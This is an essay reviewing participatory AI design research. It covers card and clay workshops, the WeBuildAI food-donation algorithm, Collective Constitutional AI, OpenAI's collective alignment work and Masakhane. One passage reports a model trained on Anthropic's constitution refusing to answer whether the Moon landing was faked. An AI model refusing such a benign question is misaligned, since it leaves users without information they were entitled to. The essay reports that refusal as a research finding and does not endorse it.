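Many projects give participants a substitute for the system, such as a diagram, a deck of cards or a mock-up. Researchers call this a boundary object if groups with different expertise can all use it but interpret it differently. On a diagram of a rent-support process, for example, the same box might make a programmer think of a database and a claimant think of the week her money didn't come, but both can point to it. *Human-Centered AI Product Prototyping with No-Code AutoML* lists the lack of such objects as one of the main obstacles to cooperation between AI experts and everyone else.

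Slides, like those Zytko and Aljasim used, mostly show what AI could do, and so do cards. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) describes a project with working-class residents of Detroit that used a card deck and a workbook titled *Building Utopias*. These introduced new terms and gave residents space to write down their own ideas about the city's economic future.

Other materials show where people could take control. *Co-Constructing Alignment* describes workshops about language models as research assistants. Participants received pictures to use as metaphors, and interface parts such as buttons and sliders, so they could show how they would want to correct a model that had gone against their values.

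Chen and colleagues used their online whiteboard to show where information goes, which is normally hidden even in a finished product. The educators placed AI functions, students and staff on the board and connected them. They then had to decide when to draw a conclusion about a student from their activity, whether the system should keep it, and who should receive it. A teacher can answer these questions without knowing how a language model works. Designing the materials took 15 preliminary sessions before the main study.

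Objects usually need people to explain them. When the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to protect individuals, it produced interactive notebooks, webinars, handbooks and videos. Lupetti and colleagues cite a study by Abdu and colleagues, which found that these were only partly successful and concluded that "boundary objects cannot travel alone". The bureau hadn't understood the range of people involved well enough, and it lacked links to trusted local experts who could have passed the material on.

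### The Shape-shifter

*The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes a method that uses cardboard and plasticine to make arguments about AI visible. In a trial in London in March 2023, each group of five to seven people took one controversy, such as the racial bias that reporters found in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. They judged it on five scales, including how many people held power over it and how easy it would be to solve. Each person cut a strip of cardboard to a length that showed their position, wrote a reason on it and stacked it on a nail. The group then cut a thicker strip for its shared view. Finally, it used plasticine to model a better version of the controversy.

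Every group departed from the instructions. Several participants disliked having to choose one point on a scale. The group discussing software that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs bent a strip into a horseshoe to show that the issue was both local and global. A participant in the COMPAS group had a strip chopped into small pieces to represent people's exclusion from the debate. On a questionnaire, the same people might have ticked the middle box, which would have hidden their objection to the question.

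However, a stack of cardboard shows what six people think about COMPAS without showing how it scores a defendant, so the method makes the controversy tangible but not the system. The 35 participants were experts on AI and society from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts, and they received a dossier on their controversy a week in advance. Lay people would probably need more help.

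### Asking people to imagine uses and harms

A survey can reach more people than a workshop, but it usually has to describe the technology in words alone. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) described an imaginary product to 295 Americans. "Tech-X" could hold conversations and follow instructions to produce text, pictures and computer code, much like the AI of the time. "Tech-X 10", set five to ten years later, had expert knowledge and could connect to other devices. Participants listed tasks for both versions and chose the one that AI would change most. They then described its benefits, the harm it could do through misuse or failure, and what would happen if nobody developed it. Half finished within about 25 minutes.

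Participants had little trouble imagining harms. Asked about misuse, 35% described social or psychological effects, such as manipulation or misinformation. Asked about failures, 34% described economic harm and 30% physical harm. When participants looked further ahead, the share of tasks that addressed societal problems rose from 0.3% for Tech-X to 8.7% for Tech-X 10.

Most participants (83%) said that developers should go ahead with the use they had chosen. The harm they expected from *not* developing it was the best predictor of this answer, ahead of the benefits and harms of developing it. But 43% thought that not developing it would have some benefit for human growth, such as learning more skills or depending less on technology. Of two participants who considered AI that would help with buying groceries, one was in favour, and the other thought that without it people would have to "go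 outside and interact in society".

Participants judged uses they had thought of themselves, so the 83% doesn't show that the public approves of most AI projects. Few claimants, for example, would have thought of a model that delays their rent. The link with the harms of not developing a use is only a correlation, and Mun and colleagues note that the answers partly reflected people's general attitude to AI. The description of Tech-X also listed abilities without error rates, so people could imagine a failure but had no basis for judging how often it would happen.

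The question about not developing the technology is worth copying. If the city asked claimants what would happen without the model, some would mention the backlog and others might suggest hiring two more caseworkers. Asking this would also make "don't build it" an ordinary answer that staff have to record.

### The Southampton workshops

Schneiders and colleagues, at the University of Southampton in England, asked lay people to make AI systems out of craft materials and then asked specialists whether those systems could work. They held three workshops in 2024 and 2025 on AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

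Eight members of the public took part in the first workshop and six in the second. They included students, priests, journalists, retirees and legal experts. After a short introduction to AI, they completed stories, including one in which the narrator wakes up to find that something extraordinary or awful has happened with an AI agent. They then built agents from Lego, Play-Doh, office supplies, stickers and magazine cuttings, and described how these might help or harm the communities they had in mind. The two workshops produced 14 artefacts, an average of one per person.

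Forty-three people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations attended the third workshop. They worked in five groups, each with two or three of the artefacts and a workbook based on the earlier sessions. The groups placed each artefact on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to estimate when someone could develop and deploy it. They also considered whether it would work in real life, how to improve it, what its limitations were, and what resources and infrastructure it would need from government and industry.

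This gave lay people's ideas an audience that might be able to act on them. But each workshop had new participants, so the makers weren't there when the specialists discussed their work. Schneiders and colleagues regret this, because they think the makers could have benefited from the discussion. The specialists probably lost something too, because the makers couldn't correct them if they misinterpreted a Play-Doh piece.

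It is hard to judge how useful the exercise was, because Schneiders and colleagues don't report the specialists' verdict on any of the 14 artefacts or describe any system that came out of them. They recommend following up each artefact with a feasibility study and further prototypes, which suggests that this had not yet happened. The specialists' task also focused on whether and when an agent could work, so they could place an agent on the timeline at 2028 even if the retiree who built it meant it as a warning.

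### What a clay model leaves out

A Play-Doh agent gives a false picture of a real system because it has a body, never makes a mistake and doesn't change after an update. The Southampton results don't show whether participants came away with false beliefs, but research on similar methods gives some reason to worry.

Wizard of Oz tests, in which a person plays the AI, can be too optimistic because it is hard for that person to reproduce the AI's errors realistically, according to *fAIlureNotes* (2023). *Grasping AI* (2023), a study of exercises for design students, found that people who act out an AI system easily slip into vague, human-like ideas of what it might do.

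Pictures have similar problems. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), participants discussed ideas for public places, and an image generator illustrated them. It couldn't show sound or movement, so when one group imagined trees that played music, the picture showed musical notes. Other pictures left out some of the participants' ideas or added things nobody had proposed. A realistic picture may be more misleading than a clay or Lego model because people can mistake it for a finished product. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* describes public discussions of carbon capture in which researchers avoided sleek promotional images so that the technology wouldn't seem inevitable.

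How much this matters depends on what the organisers want to learn. If a participant gives her Lego agent a large off switch and puts it beside a hospital bed, that is good evidence that she wants patients to be able to stop it, but not that she would accept a real agent that misunderstands one patient in 50.

Simple materials can also show some things better than a working model. The city could print the 150 applications that the lower threshold would flag on separate cards, without names, and spread them across a table. Claimants could pick out the 70 from eligible people and see that half of those came from applicants born abroad, who made up only a third of all eligible applicants. The cards would show a harm that no individual claimant could have noticed, though they wouldn't explain how the model works.

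### When the outcome is not an AI system

Objects used in participatory projects seldom become products, at least in the research that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed for CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract, then narrowed the 202 results to 26. Of these, 17 used or discussed tools, prototypes or similar materials, mostly to help people talk and reflect. Seven papers produced design ideas, ten produced theory or methods, and several analysed obstacles to participation. Eighteen of the 26 focused on defining the problem.

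The review's selection method partly explains this. Searching for "justice" in abstracts favours critical essays, and some of the 26 papers involved no participants, such as Sloane and colleagues' paper on participation-washing, which would not be expected to include software. The collection does include a few actual systems, such as Socheton, an AI tool for reproductive well-being, but the review is better evidence about academic work on justice than about participatory AI as a whole.

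Lupetti and colleagues don't regard the lack of systems as a failure. They write that in ordinary product design, people can judge participation by whether anyone adopts the product. But they argue that when the aim is social justice, the value lies in the gatherings and in the resistance that comes out of them.

Their most persuasive example is from San Diego, where residents had formed a coalition to demand a say over the city's "smart" streetlights. At a "Slightly Dystopian" hackathon, residents and researchers made mock-ups of possible uses for the streetlights' data. The coalition used the mock-ups to show people what was wrong with the city's use of data and to get the community involved, but didn't much value the ideas in them. Lupetti and colleagues point out that a boundary object can hinder the adoption of a technology as well as help it.

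The history of participatory design supports them to some extent. The Norwegian metalworkers' project produced no software either, but it led to technology agreements. A workshop that leads only to a journal article is harder to defend, because the researchers clearly benefit and the participants may not. Lupetti and colleagues criticise researchers who show support for a community only while an event lasts, and they want long-term alliances with community-led groups that could continue the work after the funding ends. Claimants who give up three evenings may not need a better model at the end, but they could reasonably expect some result beyond the workshop, such as a new clause in the vendor's contract or a decision not to buy the model.

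## Turning what people say into what a model does

Suppose everyone at a workshop about a food-donation service agrees that its algorithm should "be fair to small charities". That is too vague to program. "Small" could mean few clients, few staff or few past deliveries, and "fair" is even harder to define. If a food pantry with 50 clients and another with 500 each receive ten carloads a month, each client of the smaller pantry gets ten times as much food. If the service instead divides the 20 carloads by number of clients, the smaller pantry gets fewer than two. People who agreed on the sentence could easily disagree about which of these they meant.

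Somebody also has to decide which part of the system to change:

- **Data:** a model that learns from past deliveries will copy dispatchers who overlooked small charities, so the programmer could remove or rebalance those records.
- **Objective** (the score that the algorithm tries to make as high as possible): she could add points for small charities, but would then have to decide how many extra minutes of driving a point is worth.
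- **Rules:** she could require that no charity wait more than four weeks for a delivery.

The rule guarantees every charity something, while extra points may not help a small charity that is an hour's drive away. If the participants are no longer involved at this stage, the programmer makes the choice for them. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore argues that public input should address specific models, standards or deployments that it could change, as well as principles.

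Projects have tried to close this gap by having people build models of their own preferences, by turning their statements into written rules, and by having them supply the data and build the system themselves.

### A model for each stakeholder

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a charity to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the charities received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the ones they had used recently. The organisation wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive too far.

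The study had 23 participants, or 24 people, because a married or unmarried couple of volunteers took part as one. Three were staff, eight worked for charities that received food, six were volunteers and six worked for donors. None had a background in programming. Each went through up to four steps:

1. **Choosing factors.** From earlier interviews with stakeholders, the researchers took eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate where a charity's clients live, its number of clients, and the weeks since its last donation.
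2. **Comparing cases.** A web tool showed two invented charities at a time, and the participant picked which should get the food. After 40 to 50 choices, the researchers could calculate how much weight that person gave each factor.
3. **Writing rules.** Participants who wanted to go further gave each factor points directly, then tried out their scoring system on a few cases.
4. **Picking a model.** The researchers tested the calculated model and the handwritten one on 50 new comparisons. The participant saw where they disagreed and chose one.

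In the calculated models, a charity's score is the sum of its factors, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. The weights define what is "fair", so nobody has to define it in words. In an invented example, a person gives poverty a weight of +3 and travel time a weight of −2, where both factors run from 0 to 1. A charity with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. A nearer charity in a better-off area, with values of 0.4 and 0.1, scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the first charity gets the food.

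Of the 15 people who finished all the steps, ten chose the calculated model and five their own rules. One charity worker kept his rules even though they matched only 76% of his new choices, compared with 90% for the calculated model. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

The method also affected what people asked for. A staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared individual charities, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while comparing cases brings out the constraints they work under. A developer who uses only one of these methods therefore influences the answer by choosing it.

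### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible charities. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

Suppose donors rank three charities A, B, C; volunteers rank them B, C, A; and the charities' representatives rank them C, B, A.

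| Option | Donors | Volunteers | Charities | Total | Total if charities count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **7** |

B wins with 4 points. B and C tie at 5 if the charities' votes count twice, and C wins 7 to 6 if they count three times. The Borda count can't determine how much each group's votes should count, so whoever sets those weights is making a value judgement that may decide who gets the food.

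Lee and colleagues asked the participants to decide how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought that groups should have different weights, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the most mainly because staff know the whole operation. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, roughly as many as five charity representatives together.

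Participants rarely get to choose how much each group's vote counts, and they may well have been right about who knew most. But the weights were averages from a group in which the researchers had decided how many donors, charity workers and staff to include. A group with more charity workers might have chosen different weights. The method still requires someone to decide who gets to set them.

The group did not include the charities' clients, who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually didn't know where the food came from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Charity staff spoke for the clients. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a bachelor's degree.

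### What the food algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 real donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (Gini index, 0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
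| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without lengthening the drives. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers had to deal with on the day, such as a charity with a full fridge. Lee and colleagues planned to run a field trial next. They also designed the tool so that a dispatcher sees the top twelve charities and makes the final choice.

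The results don't show that participation caused the improvement either. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm a programmer wrote alone. Choosing charities at random gave a Gini index of 32, so part of the gain probably came from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence of the participants' influence, because every group's average model favoured those areas, though a programmer working alone might have favoured them too.

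Participants disagreed about whether larger or smaller organisations should come first, and most gave size little weight, so their preferences would largely have cancelled out for a small charity. The staff's concern for charities that had waited a long time would have helped it more.

Some of the most useful results came before any voting. Staff discovered that they disagreed about size and poverty. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from their models that many didn't. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," she said. But one volunteer came to trust the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

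More generally, voting on preferences limits people to the options they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to ask for a better one nearby. Similarly, the participants in Pittsburgh could decide which charity came first but couldn't ask the shops for more food.

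### A constitution for a chatbot

People can set the weights in a food-matching algorithm that has only eight factors. A language model has billions of parameters that mean nothing individually, so AI labs have asked the public for written rules instead.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, then picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, the constitution. Further training makes answers like the one it picked more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to supply the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles.

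The team recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company's tools couldn't track. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in pilots. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The team provided 21 example statements to start with, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

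It took researchers several steps to turn these into training instructions:

1. **Moderation.** They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.
2. **Selection.** Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% and 80% agreed, the result was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
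3. **Cut-off.** Anthropic's constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The cut-off came out at 0.723, just above the 0.72 in the example.
4. **Rewording.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the resulting 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Rewording a statement as a principle doesn't make it precise. "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" is hardly more usable to a programmer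 than "be fair to small charities". The principles can also conflict, since one is to answer "without filter" and another is to choose the response that least encourages unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues didn't rank the principles, so they left such conflicts to the model.

### Whose agreement counted

A statement needed support in both groups to pass, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. If everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement but only 40% of the smaller group did, it would score 0.40 and fail, even with a large overall majority.

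A minority could therefore block a principle, but it couldn't get one adopted that others disliked. To block one, it had to be large and distinctive enough for the software to treat it as a group. People who use screen readers, for instance, would probably have been spread across both groups. They still benefited, because most participants supported a principle on disability.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) objects that selecting for agreement removed the contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should put the individual or the collective good first. This seems a serious loss, because a company's staff should be least confident that they know what the public thinks on questions that divide it. Most people could guess without a vote that the public wants a chatbot to be honest. Still, a principle that half the public rejects is a poor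 default for everyone. The team could have published the contested questions with the votes for each side and explained how the model would handle them.

### What the public's constitution changed

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, especially disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them equally helpful.

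The result for harm is unclear, because Huang and colleagues label the same scores "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. The models differed by 22 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. At that difference, raters would pick one model over the other about 53% of the time, so it hardly matters which label is right.

The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the one with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences, so this example doesn't show how often users would notice a difference.

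Nobody can say which principle had which effect. The team had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow a particular principle. The bias might have fallen because of the principle on disability, the many principles on impartiality, or the list as a whole.

The experiment's one clear effect on a commercial product was a principle about respecting disability rights. Anthropic added it to the constitution of Claude 3, released in 2024, and credited the public process. The other 74 principles remained part of a research project, although about half expressed ideas that Anthropic already used.

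In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that explains its reasons at length, because it thinks a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way. The new document is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, and mentions no public panel. Explanations may well work better than bare principles, especially when principles conflict. But people can vote on a sentence in a few seconds, and it is much harder to see how 1,000 of them could write or amend a document that long. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* had praised the older method partly because the public could understand and debate a short list.

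### OpenAI's collective alignment

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI asked people to judge responses rather than propose principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Each person saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated a set of criteria. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a catalogue entry for the published data, lists 18,384 evaluations from 1,012 people, or about 18 each.

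OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. This ranking agreed with people's choices about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's choices. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons that had little to do with the document.

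The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher picked up that participants would want a chatbot to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the views of a million people.

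OpenAI made the final selection in an internal review, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as political manipulation on a very large scale. It is reasonable for a company to consider such risks, and someone comparing four answers to one prompt would be unlikely to think of them. The review also meant that participants' views counted most where they didn't conflict with OpenAI's own plans and policies. Proposals that affected the Spec's highest-level rules were the least likely to succeed. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct any misunderstanding of their views.

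The company continued this work with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the same participants' comments into criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts. The criteria are much more specific than a principle such as "be fair". One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the response to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. Some wanted it to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

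Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria and a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For the manager's prompt, the shorter set includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. As with Anthropic's cut-off, the shorter set is easier to use partly because it leaves out the disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it tends to reflect the group's dominant views, and they kept the full set so that others could study the disagreements.

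They also tested whether the criteria captured what people wanted. In a second study, 982 people, 297 of them new, ranked fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores predicted the group's average ranking fairly well, matching it on about 75% of pairs. The team used the scores to compare existing GPT-5 models, not to train a new one.

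In its account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Other researchers have gathered much larger sets of preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) converted survey answers from 92 countries into artificial training examples, because language models disproportionately reflect Western values. Training on these examples could make a chatbot less parochial, but the people who answered a general survey about their values had no say in how anyone would use their answers to train one.

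### Translation by the people who speak the language

Someone who wants a model to translate Swahili properly can supply good translations instead of stating a principle. Masakhane, an online community that builds translation tools for African languages, worked this way. According to Elmqvist and colleagues' summary of its 2020 paper, the community developed systems for more than 30 languages and produced new datasets and benchmarks. People without formal training made scientific contributions.

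The gap between people's input and the model's behaviour is smaller in translation. The Swahili sentence "Yeye ni daktari" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because Swahili pronouns don't show gender. If nearly all the English examples in the training data use "he", the model will probably learn to use "he" too. A contributor who notices this can add examples with "she", or ask for a system that offers both translations. Any bilingual speaker can then type in a sentence to see whether the problem has gone, which is easier than checking whether a chatbot has become more "respectful".

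Members could move between supplying sentences and building models, so they also depended less on outsiders to interpret what they wanted. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects, only the companies' researchers could train the model.

Elmqvist and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that participation doesn't have to stay small and local. But Masakhane grew by adding languages, and speakers of each language could largely judge their own system without having to agree with everyone else on one set of values. A general-purpose chatbot has a single set of defaults for people who disagree, which is much harder to build together.

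### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues call this problem the participatory ceiling, and they give two reasons for it.

The first is that the few organisations with the data and computers to train such models have little reason to share power over decisions. An advisory board might criticise a company in public, and the company has less need to find out about harm for which it isn't legally liable. Lab staff described similar obstacles in interviews. Releasing a model openly doesn't remove the problem, because few other institutions can afford to train or run one at scale.

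The second reason is that participation works best when people discuss a situation they know, and this would remain true even if a charity or a government built the model. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher deciding whether a chatbot should value "being respectful" more than "conveying clear intentions", both taken from the public constitution. She would have far more to say about an AI tutor in her own classroom.

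One review graded several kinds of public input to foundation models using Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation, which range from consulting people to letting them own the process. In the most common way of training models on human feedback, paid workers repeatedly choose the better of two answers, which the review graded as only consulting them. Public rule-writing was also only consultation in terms of the stakes, because participants couldn't decide what data the model learned from or where it would be used. Outside experts who tested models for dangerous behaviour sometimes discussed their findings with developers but didn't decide how to respond to those findings.

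UbuntuAI came closest to the ceiling. The project, which was still exploratory, proposed that African artists build a collection of their work together and license it to AI developers for payment.

### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues propose dividing the work into three layers, which they name after the parts of a floor:

- **Foundation:** the general-purpose model.
- **Subfloor:** shared data, tests, standards and adapted models for one field, such as healthcare or journalism. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would own most of it.
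- **Surface:** a particular tool in a particular place, where the people affected can also decide not to use it.

They illustrate this with three hypothetical cases. In the first, hospitals want software that listens to appointments and writes notes. Patients' organisations would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, fine-tune a shared speech model and check it for known risks, such as errors in Black women's maternity care. Each hospital would then decide with its patients whether to use the tool. A single clinic couldn't collect enough recordings, and the model's original developer wouldn't know which mistakes were dangerous.

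In the second, a media union negotiates for writers whose articles end up in training data. It could demand that developers remove the articles or pay for them, which would give the middle layer influence over the foundation. Several hundred newspapers might have much more bargaining power against a large lab than a single freelancer, who has almost none.

In the third case, banks use language models to detect fraud. Cardholders could report wrongly declined payments to a hotline, and working groups of advocates and people with experience of the problem would look for patterns and write guidance. Suresh and colleagues suggest organising these groups around the payment card industry's own standards council. This fits their argument badly, because they meant the middle layer to get around companies' reluctance to share control.

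The same structure could work for a chatbot that explains a city's rent-support rules. A national tenants' association could maintain 500 test questions about eviction and have lawyers check the answers. Each city would add questions on its local rules and ask claimants whether they wanted the chatbot at all. The claimants wouldn't have to start by discussing what "helpful" means, and they would have tests that they couldn't have written themselves in three evenings.

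Nobody has shown that the proposal works, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. If the chatbot gives a tenant disastrous advice, the lab, the association and the city could all blame each other. A middle layer with a very broad task, such as representing the English language, would concentrate power again. The work would also fall on people who already have too much to do. Suresh and colleagues say less about funding, although someone would have to pay the lawyers each time the law changes.

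### Above the foundation model or inside it

Elmqvist and colleagues think participation has "the most traction" above the foundation model, in the adapted systems their own framework concentrates on. The labs' projects seem to contradict this, since votes by 1,000 people changed how a general-purpose model behaved.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's two models had the same original training data and the public's principles came in only during fine-tuning, much as the Montréal residents' judgements did. The more important difference is that a lab's fine-tuning sets the defaults for everyone who uses the model, so each participant has only a very small influence on how it behaves for all those users.

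| Project | What people contributed | Who made the final selection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Choices between charities | Participants' models, by weighted vote, then a dispatcher | Recommendations, tested on past donations |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Researchers, with a cut-off based on the votes | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
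| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of responses, with reasons | OpenAI's internal review | Parts of the Model Spec |
| Masakhane | Translations and models | Largely the contributors | Translation systems for more than 30 languages |

After Anthropic's researchers had moderated the statements and set the cut-off, the votes decided which ideas went into the constitution. This was close to a binding vote, but it applied to an experimental model that the company didn't have to sell. OpenAI's project concerned the rules for its actual products, and the company kept every decision for itself. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these fit the suspicion that labs give the public more say when less depends on the result.

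The Aarhus group is probably right about control. Participants had the most control in Pittsburgh and in Masakhane, where the system had a definite purpose and people could recognise a bad result. But people working on a system built on a foundation model can't easily fix faults in the foundation model itself. As Suresh and colleagues point out, a fine-tuned model inherits the biases of the one it came from. If a foundation model stereotypes disabled people, every hospital and city that builds on it has to discover and correct the same fault, and some won't. The principle on disability rights in Claude's constitution is a modest result for 38,252 votes, but it applied wherever people used the model.

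A lab could give such input more influence without giving up control of the whole model. Before the vote, it could promise to adopt any statement that passes a published threshold or explain publicly why it won't. It could then show participants the final wording before training begins. It could also send contested questions to people who know the setting. A thousand members of the public can reasonably decide that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, but tenants and housing lawyers are better placed to say when it should stop answering and tell someone to call a solicitor.
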